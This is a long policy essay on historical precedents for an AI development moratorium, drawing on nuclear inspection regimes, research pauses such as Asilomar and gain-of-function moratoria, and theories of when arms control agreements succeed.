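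The agreement gained time, but critics objected that its main limits would expire after ten to fifteen years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, though the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April. Most of the work of enrichment is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent contains about 26, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains fewer than one, so little remains to be removed before it reaches 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons.

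On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, mainly by failing to explain nuclear material and work at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. They had worked in Iran almost every day and had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since then, nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm where that uranium is.

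The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned that autumn to many of the sites the attacks had not damaged. An agreement signed in Cairo in September was supposed to restore the rest of their access. On 20 November the board demanded information about the uranium, and the same day Iran declared that the agreement had ended. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

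Inspectors also want to see a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the Israeli attack began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Satellite images from February 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they do not show what the vehicles were carrying.

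In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States had argued that the board had waited more than a year and that no technical or safety problem kept inspectors out. Iran replies that it cannot allow normal inspections while it is under threat of attack. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, it also complains that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. An American offer of $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work has added to its suspicion that inspectors might spy.

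In a report of 13 November the IAEA urged Iran to accept "incremental steps" towards renewed inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency repeated that it could not rule out the diversion of material, which is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. But the uranium would be enough for about ten bombs, and a government that wanted a bomb would behave much as Iran has. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the best source of information on what remained. A country that expects inspectors' findings to lead to air strikes will be reluctant to let them in, and any agreement that relies on force as its final penalty will have this problem.

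### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own fissile material out of compulsory safeguards and limited their missiles instead. Three treaties did most of the inspecting:

| Treaty | In force | Limit for each side | Short-notice inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 20 at first, later 15 and then 10, until 2001 |
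| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Up to 28 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 |

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union declared their missiles to each other. Inspectors confirmed the declarations and then watched the missiles being destroyed. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

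The negotiators also had to make sure that factories had stopped making the banned missiles. A plant at Votkinsk, in central Russia, had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike, so an SS-20 could have left the factory disguised as an SS-25. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray the missile containers that came out. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a factory in Utah. The arrangement worked because a missile is too large to leave a factory unnoticed. It lasted thirteen years, and all INF inspections had ended by 2001, well before the dispute over a Russian cruise missile that ended the treaty in 2019.

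START I gave each mobile missile a unique serial number that inspectors could read, and New START extended this to every long-range missile and bomber. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year and told each other when a missile moved, left the factory or was sent to be destroyed. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 of these notices under New START. Inspectors at a base could check the numbers against the list. A single missile with no number, or with a number that belonged elsewhere, would reveal a violation, so inspectors did not have to find every missile.

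Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them. START I went further and banned most encryption of the signals that missiles send back during test flights, so that each side could learn what the other's missiles could do.

Satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so New START sent inspectors to missile bases. At each base, they received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each, then chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose, with covers over the warheads to protect their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They could use radiation detectors to check anything that the hosts said was not nuclear. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020.

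### After New START

The inspections never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, saying that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine fight Russia. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped sending data, though both countries said they were keeping to the limits. By then each had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's claim.

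New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than fifty years. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump ignored the offer, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. Trump called the treaty a bad deal and wants a new one that includes China. China has refused. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each, and a common ceiling would either lock in its smaller arsenal or let it build many more warheads. Russia wants Britain and France included as well.

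Nothing has replaced the treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

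The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, so neither could build hundreds of new ones in secret. Adding warheads to existing missiles would be quicker and much harder to see. Many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and both countries have spare warheads in storage.

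## Pauses and restrictions on scientific research

The treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons do not restrict most research. A moratorium on advanced AI would have to restrict research directly, because developing the model is itself the step that people fear. Since 1939, scientists and governments have tried several times to restrict research, either by not publishing results or by stopping certain experiments.

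### Keeping fission results secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933 and feared they could lead to enormously powerful bombs. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work, and it would not have worked by the methods he then had in mind. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

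The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the danger more real. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They finished writing up the work just as German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi had answered an earlier request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he now agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

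Szilard's circle then proposed a wider arrangement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who made each discovery first, but editors would hold them back while laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Leading British and American physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, refused in April 1939. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. The French might also lose funding for their work on nuclear power if they published second. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

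Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. The American government's uranium committee offered no rules, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. By the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee circulated them by mail and decided which to withhold. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Nobody had legal power to enforce this arrangement, but the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls it "very successful". It was still nominally in effect in June 1945, although by then war work had left few physicists with papers to submit.

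At least one withheld result may have mattered. Fermi and a colleague found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, concludes more cautiously that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that the project was far behind for other reasons.

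Withholding publication can also reveal that secret research is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The secrecy also did not stop any research. It protected the lead of the American project, and Szilard himself had helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb in 1939.

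### Cryptography

American officials had less success with cryptography, the science of codes. Until the 1970s it belonged almost entirely to governments. Then academics with public funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong codes would spread abroad. According to Vermeer, the NSA tried and failed to make the National Science Foundation stop funding the research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its symposium on cryptography could violate arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings.

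The agency had more success when it negotiated. From 1979 it worked with universities on a system for reviewing research before publication, and many academics accepted that it had a legitimate interest. That acceptance weakened as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption. The government still classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program that soon spread on the internet. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the program's code as a book, took it abroad and scanned it into a computer. Federal courts began to treat encryption code as protected speech. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the export restrictions.

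Vermeer concludes that the controls probably limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that determined users got it anyway. American companies lost sales. Software makers also deliberately built weak versions for export, and in 2023 specialists were still finding security holes linked to this practice.

The fission physicists had chosen their own restrictions, shared an enemy and had no customers waiting for their results. Turning those results into a bomb also required uranium and a large industrial effort, whereas cryptographers needed only a computer and businesses wanted encryption. British government mathematicians had discovered public-key methods before the American academics but kept them secret, so suppressing the American papers might only have delayed the idea until someone else found it.

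### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and his colleagues made recombinant DNA using a virus that can cause tumours in animals. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that laboratory workers might be at risk if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers.

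The academy set up a committee under Berg, which replied in July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It could not enforce the moratorium, but later accounts agree that researchers everywhere observed it.

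About 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. On the last night a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that this frightened the participants and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and backed the recommendations by a large majority.

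After a seven-month moratorium, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. They still deferred a few, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria and had three levels. At the middle level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of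 the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Companies followed the rules too, though they were not required to. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that the Asilomar protocols are still in force in the United States, but the NIH has relaxed them so far that they now constrain little.

### Why scientists complied

Nearly everyone in the field depended on the same kind of public funder, a small number of journals and the good opinion of colleagues. The letter's signatories included many of the best-known molecular biologists, so a researcher who ignored them risked a great deal for one experiment. Social pressure seems to have been enough during the moratorium, because the NIH did not enforce any rules until 1976. The 2023 letter asking for an AI pause had many more signatories, but they had no such influence over the laboratories it addressed.

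Scientists also gave up little, because they could do other experiments and knew that a meeting would soon review the moratorium. Grace reports that the committee kept its list of postponed experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Scientists could then do most of the postponed work more safely, using weakened bacteria and better laboratories. Scientists also wanted to avoid outside regulation. Members of Congress proposed laws in the 1970s, but none passed.

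Compliance may have been less universal than people remember. Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. But the Soviet government had recently founded Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, to exploit the same genetics, and nobody at the meeting could have checked what its laboratories were doing.

### The objection that the hazard was small

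Critics of the Asilomar example point out that the feared hazard never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The scientists soon learned that they could safely continue, so nobody found out whether they would have given up a valuable line of research permanently. In a 1977 interview quoted by the history of science magazine *Distillations*, Berg said he did not know whether he would make the same choice again.

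Grace replies that caution can be right even when a disaster is unlikely. The scientists who asked for a pause thought the danger was serious enough to investigate first, though they did not necessarily think the experiments would prove dangerous, and seven months was a short delay. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

This supports the decision to pause but does not show that the safeguards would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace also imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and new precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes brief stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by only about a month. The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence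 if losing control of it once were fatal.

Grace is also unsure whether the Asilomar scientists would have extended the halt if the evidence had looked worse but remained uncertain. Many wanted to return to their experiments, some believed nobody should ever restrict science, and several organisers noticed that researchers tended to think their own work was safer than other people's. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) adds that letting scientists govern themselves protected their independence at first but eventually made the public distrust them.

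### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each created a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Its supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an accident would happen or that someone would copy the methods.

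In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The following month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended the pause and kept to it until January 2013, when they said the public had had time to discuss the work and several governments had reviewed their rules. The advisory board had meanwhile changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012, so the pause did not stop other people from learning the methods.

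A series of accidents in American government laboratories in 2014 led the White House to stop new funding that October for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. Fouchier and Kawaoka eventually received permission to resume.

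The funding pause lasted more than three years because a single government paid for much of the work. It could not restrict laboratories funded privately or by other governments, and its effect depended on which experiments it covered. In 2016, for example, the NIH accepted that a project combining parts of bat coronaviruses, carried out partly in Wuhan, fell outside the pause. As a condition, it required the researchers to stop work and report the result if any new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, the NIH said the American grant holder had failed to report such a result promptly, which the grant holder disputed.

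In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal research money for up to five years. That July, the NIH suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. The White House had 120 days to write the new policy, but the September deadline passed without one, so officials had stopped grants before agreeing on which research to restrict. Many researchers will accept a temporary pause, but one without clear limits or an end date gives them more reason to seek exemptions or look for money elsewhere.

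### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. It became practical after 2013 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists soon called for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed.

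In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese investigators said that he had raised his own money, avoided supervision and forged an ethics approval. He therefore bypassed the funders and review boards that might have stopped him. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew of his plans and did not prevent them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His case shows that a voluntary moratorium can do little against one determined person with modest equipment, although his punishment may have deterred others.

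In 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists called for governments to adopt a global moratorium of perhaps five years on heritable human genome editing. Other leading scientists thought this unhelpful. The American science academies and the World Health Organization later recommended conditions and oversight, but not a strict moratorium. People disagreed partly about whether parents should ever be allowed to choose heritable changes, a question that further safety tests could not settle. Berg had predicted this problem. He thought the Asilomar method worked because scientists addressed a safety question before opponents had organised, and that it would fail where people disagreed about ethics or had money at stake.

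In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. By the end of that year several American start-ups were working on it, among them Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which had raised about $30 million. Preventive says it will first establish whether the method can be made safe. Congress still blocks clinical use in the United States by forbidding the drug regulator to consider applications for trials that would create gene-edited babies. But a private company does not need a public grant, and it can look for a country with looser rules. At a national dialogue in Pretoria, officials and researchers discussed whether South Africa should ever allow heritable editing.

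### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for instance, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who study the idea think it is probably at least ten years away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose key molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists asked funders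 not to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the signatories had hoped to make mirror cells but gave up that goal.

Conditions for a pause on creating mirror bacteria are about as favourable as they were in 1974, when scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments. Only a few laboratories have the necessary skills, most depend on public funding, and no company is waiting to sell mirror bacteria. Researchers expect the main practical benefit of mirror biology to be long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without living cells.

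Researchers have found it harder to agree on which steps towards a mirror cell should be forbidden, a question they discussed at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the last step would let laboratories develop everything else they needed to make one, while an earlier limit would block useful medicine.

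With mirror life, scientists are also trying to act before anyone has much to lose. Vermeer describes the general difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change while its effects are still hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, changing it has become expensive. A few laboratories lose little by giving up an organism that nobody can yet make. Frontier AI already has paying customers and companies that depend on it, so funders and journals could not stop it by the same means.

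## Why some bans hold and most are never agreed

Governments build most weapons without any agreed limit on them. Coe and Vaynman find this puzzling in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could have kept the same balance of power and saved much of the money. Scholars offer several explanations, and the cases in earlier sections provide a test of each.

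### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who wrote the CNAS study of arms control, separate desirability from feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value set against its "horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk that it will destabilise a crisis or upset the political order. Feasibility depends on four things:

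- whether the rule is clear
- whether armed forces can obey it in practice
- whether each side can check on the others
- how many countries have to agree

Governments gave up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because no other weapon can replace them. Gas has some military value, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but an army that uses it must expect the same in return. CNAS attributes restraint in wartime mainly to this fear of reprisal and finds that an agreement's legal status makes little difference. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet, though no treaty required it to, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one.

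Some limits failed even though governments wanted them. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed that submarines and bombers could attack some targets but not others. These rules collapsed in war because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship was easy to sink, and bomber crews often could not hit a factory without hitting the houses around it. Complete bans on a weapon, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, have mostly done better because any use is plainly a violation.

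Bans on new technologies are especially hard to word. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany released gas from canisters instead. CNAS therefore prefers early bans that describe a weapon's intended effect, since the technical details will change. It also compares a ban on all military AI to a late-nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", which nobody could have defined or kept.

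The study ends with a table of 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Grouping CNAS's verdicts gives these totals:

| Verdict | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers |
| Generally or largely successful | 8 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Mixed, or some success | 4 | Missile export controls |
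| Overtaken by technology but kept in spirit | 1 | Small exploding bullets |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on navies between the world wars |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | INF Treaty |
| Failed | 6 | The medieval Church's ban on crossbows |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 (about 59 per cent) succeeded wholly or largely. That figure is too encouraging, because the table leaves out all the weapons that nobody tried to limit, and several of the successes kept weapons out of places where few governments wanted them, such as Antarctica and the moon. The table also counts the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful despite the huge Soviet programme, and rates the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons a success, although the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers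 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

### Enough transparency, but not too much

The obvious reason for refusing an agreement is fear that the other side will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States rarely do so, because inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also find out how to attack the base where they are looking for it. An agreement therefore has to satisfy this condition:

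lowest transparency that deters cheating ≤ highest transparency that is safe for the inspected state

Suppose state A wants state B not to build a weapon. Each year that B tries in secret, it has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 50 units to B, a year's attempt costs 2, and B loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 20, if it succeeds (because A then sees the weapon) or if A detects the attempt first. If A's chance of detecting a failed attempt is p, B's expected gain from a year of cheating is

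0.2 × 50 − 2 − 20 × (0.2 + 0.8p) = 4 − 16p

Cheating stops paying when p reaches 0.25, which is the lower bound.

The upper bound depends on A. Suppose the agreement is worth 30 to A, while attacking B or starting an arms race would be worth 15, plus 30p for the secrets A learns from its inspections, where p is the chance of detection. A prefers the agreement only if 15 + 30p is no more than 30, so p can be no higher than 0.5. Inspections that give a detection chance between 25 and 50 per cent therefore suit both sides.

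Now suppose that the inspectors must enter military bases, where they learn much more, and A's gain from these secrets rises to 100p. The upper bound falls to 0.15, below the lower one, and no agreement is possible. The same happens if the weapon is more tempting. If success is worth 100 to B instead of 50, A needs a detection chance of 87.5 per cent, which is far more openness than B can safely allow. (The numbers are hypothetical, and the published model is more complicated. It also allows B to expel the inspectors and then arm openly.)

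There are two ways round the problem. If A's satellites and spies already give it a 25 per cent chance of detecting a violation, B need not admit inspectors. Alternatively, if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, the upper bound would disappear. Coe and Vaynman conclude that even a decisive weapon could then be controlled, because A would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than without the agreement. This is why privacy-preserving checks on data centres matter so much to proposals for AI.

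The conclusion assumes that both sides prefer an agreement to a race. War on the Rocks notes that a country which expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rival, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise first asks why adversaries would negotiate at all, and then how they could enforce a deal.

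### How well the two bounds fit the record

The great powers limited battleships between the world wars but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about their number. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors because aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely in the 1920s and thought the supervision worked, but Britain would not accept anything similar at home. It had promised to help defend France, and its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that inspectors would expose this "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister called it, and that France would then stop trusting the promise.

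Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct weapons inspectors in the 1990s even after he had no weapons to hide. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes, but that office also protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Many American officials took his obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that permanent inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the United States could have prevented the 2003 war, but Saddam could not safely accept them.

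In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides agreed after narrowing the inspections and finding a way to check missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Khrushchev similarly feared that test-ban inspectors would discover how few missiles he had.

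The theory explains the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention better than its existence. States signed it although nobody could see what the others were doing. The Soviet Union then cheated, as the theory would predict of a state with a strong temptation and a small chance of discovery. Another limitation is that Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, though the arms races they chose account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

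### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use two scales to assess which technologies make inspection difficult. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

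| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | High | Low | Limits, at first checked by satellite |
| Battleships | High | High | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Biology | Low | High | A ban without inspectors |
| AI chips | High for a large data centre, low for the work inside | High | No treaty limits |

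A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because their space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in silos while space rockets still flew from well-known launch pads, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Satellites improved at about the same time as missiles moved into silos, so it is unclear from this case which change mattered more.

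Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect military AI to fall into it. An article in War on the Rocks places the computers that train AI somewhere between missiles and biology. A data centre is much easier to find than a fermenter, but it may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next, and an inspector who checks its work could learn how quickly the country can expand its computing power. Fujimoto and Benz add that missile inspectors could measure physical signs such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, but no comparable test reveals what an AI system might do.

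A moratorium would avoid part of this difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with separating military AI from civilian AI, but a ban on all training above a certain size would treat companies and armies alike. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. A broader AI ban would likewise be easier to check, but ordinary users and companies would lose more.

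### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The most successful international restriction on a useful technology is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers industrial chemicals rather than weapons. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, but they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

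The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains why countries joined the Montreal Protocol instead of leaving others to give up CFCs. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty or buy products containing them, such as refrigerators, from those countries, so each new member made it more expensive to stay out. Suppose a country saves 10 units by continuing to use CFCs but loses 1 unit of trade for every member of the treaty. It would stay out if there were five members but join if there were twenty. Early members also needed to know that they would not be acting alone, so the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

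Substitutes kept down the cost of cutting CFCs. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, was developing replacements and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that year that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country made them. The United States therefore had reason to act even without the trade penalties Barrett describes, which mattered more for countries with less to gain.

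The obvious trade penalty in AI would be for members of a moratorium to sell advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to large data centres only to one another, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict trade with outsiders. But exclusion works best against a country that cannot make the goods itself. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that after Washington tightened its chip controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year. A country that hoped to gain power over everyone else by staying outside an AI moratorium would also put up with much larger trade losses than one that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol to keep using a cheap coolant.

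Existing models and specialised systems for medicine or engineering could replace some of what companies would lose under a moratorium, but they would not give a government the military lead it might hope to get from superintelligence. The nearest substitute is confidence that no rival will get that lead either, which again requires verification.

### The objection that states ban what they no longer want

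A sceptic can accept all these explanations and still say that they describe minor restrictions. CNAS concedes that many successful agreements cover weapons that were not especially effective. Others served the interests of the states that wrote them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage over a rival as an aim of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that President Nixon pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used agreements partly to protect their joint dominance. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues that a century of agreements has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage because Americans expected others to keep their word.

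Yet rivals have also limited weapons they valued. Five entries in the CNAS table are clear examples: battleships, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, long-range nuclear forces, and tanks and aircraft in Europe. In 1922 the battleship was the main measure of naval power, but the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap many of theirs and, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI moratorium, since it stopped an expensive race between rivals for a technology they all wanted. The agreement restrained battleship building until Japan abandoned it in the mid-1930s, although the powers kept spending on other arms.

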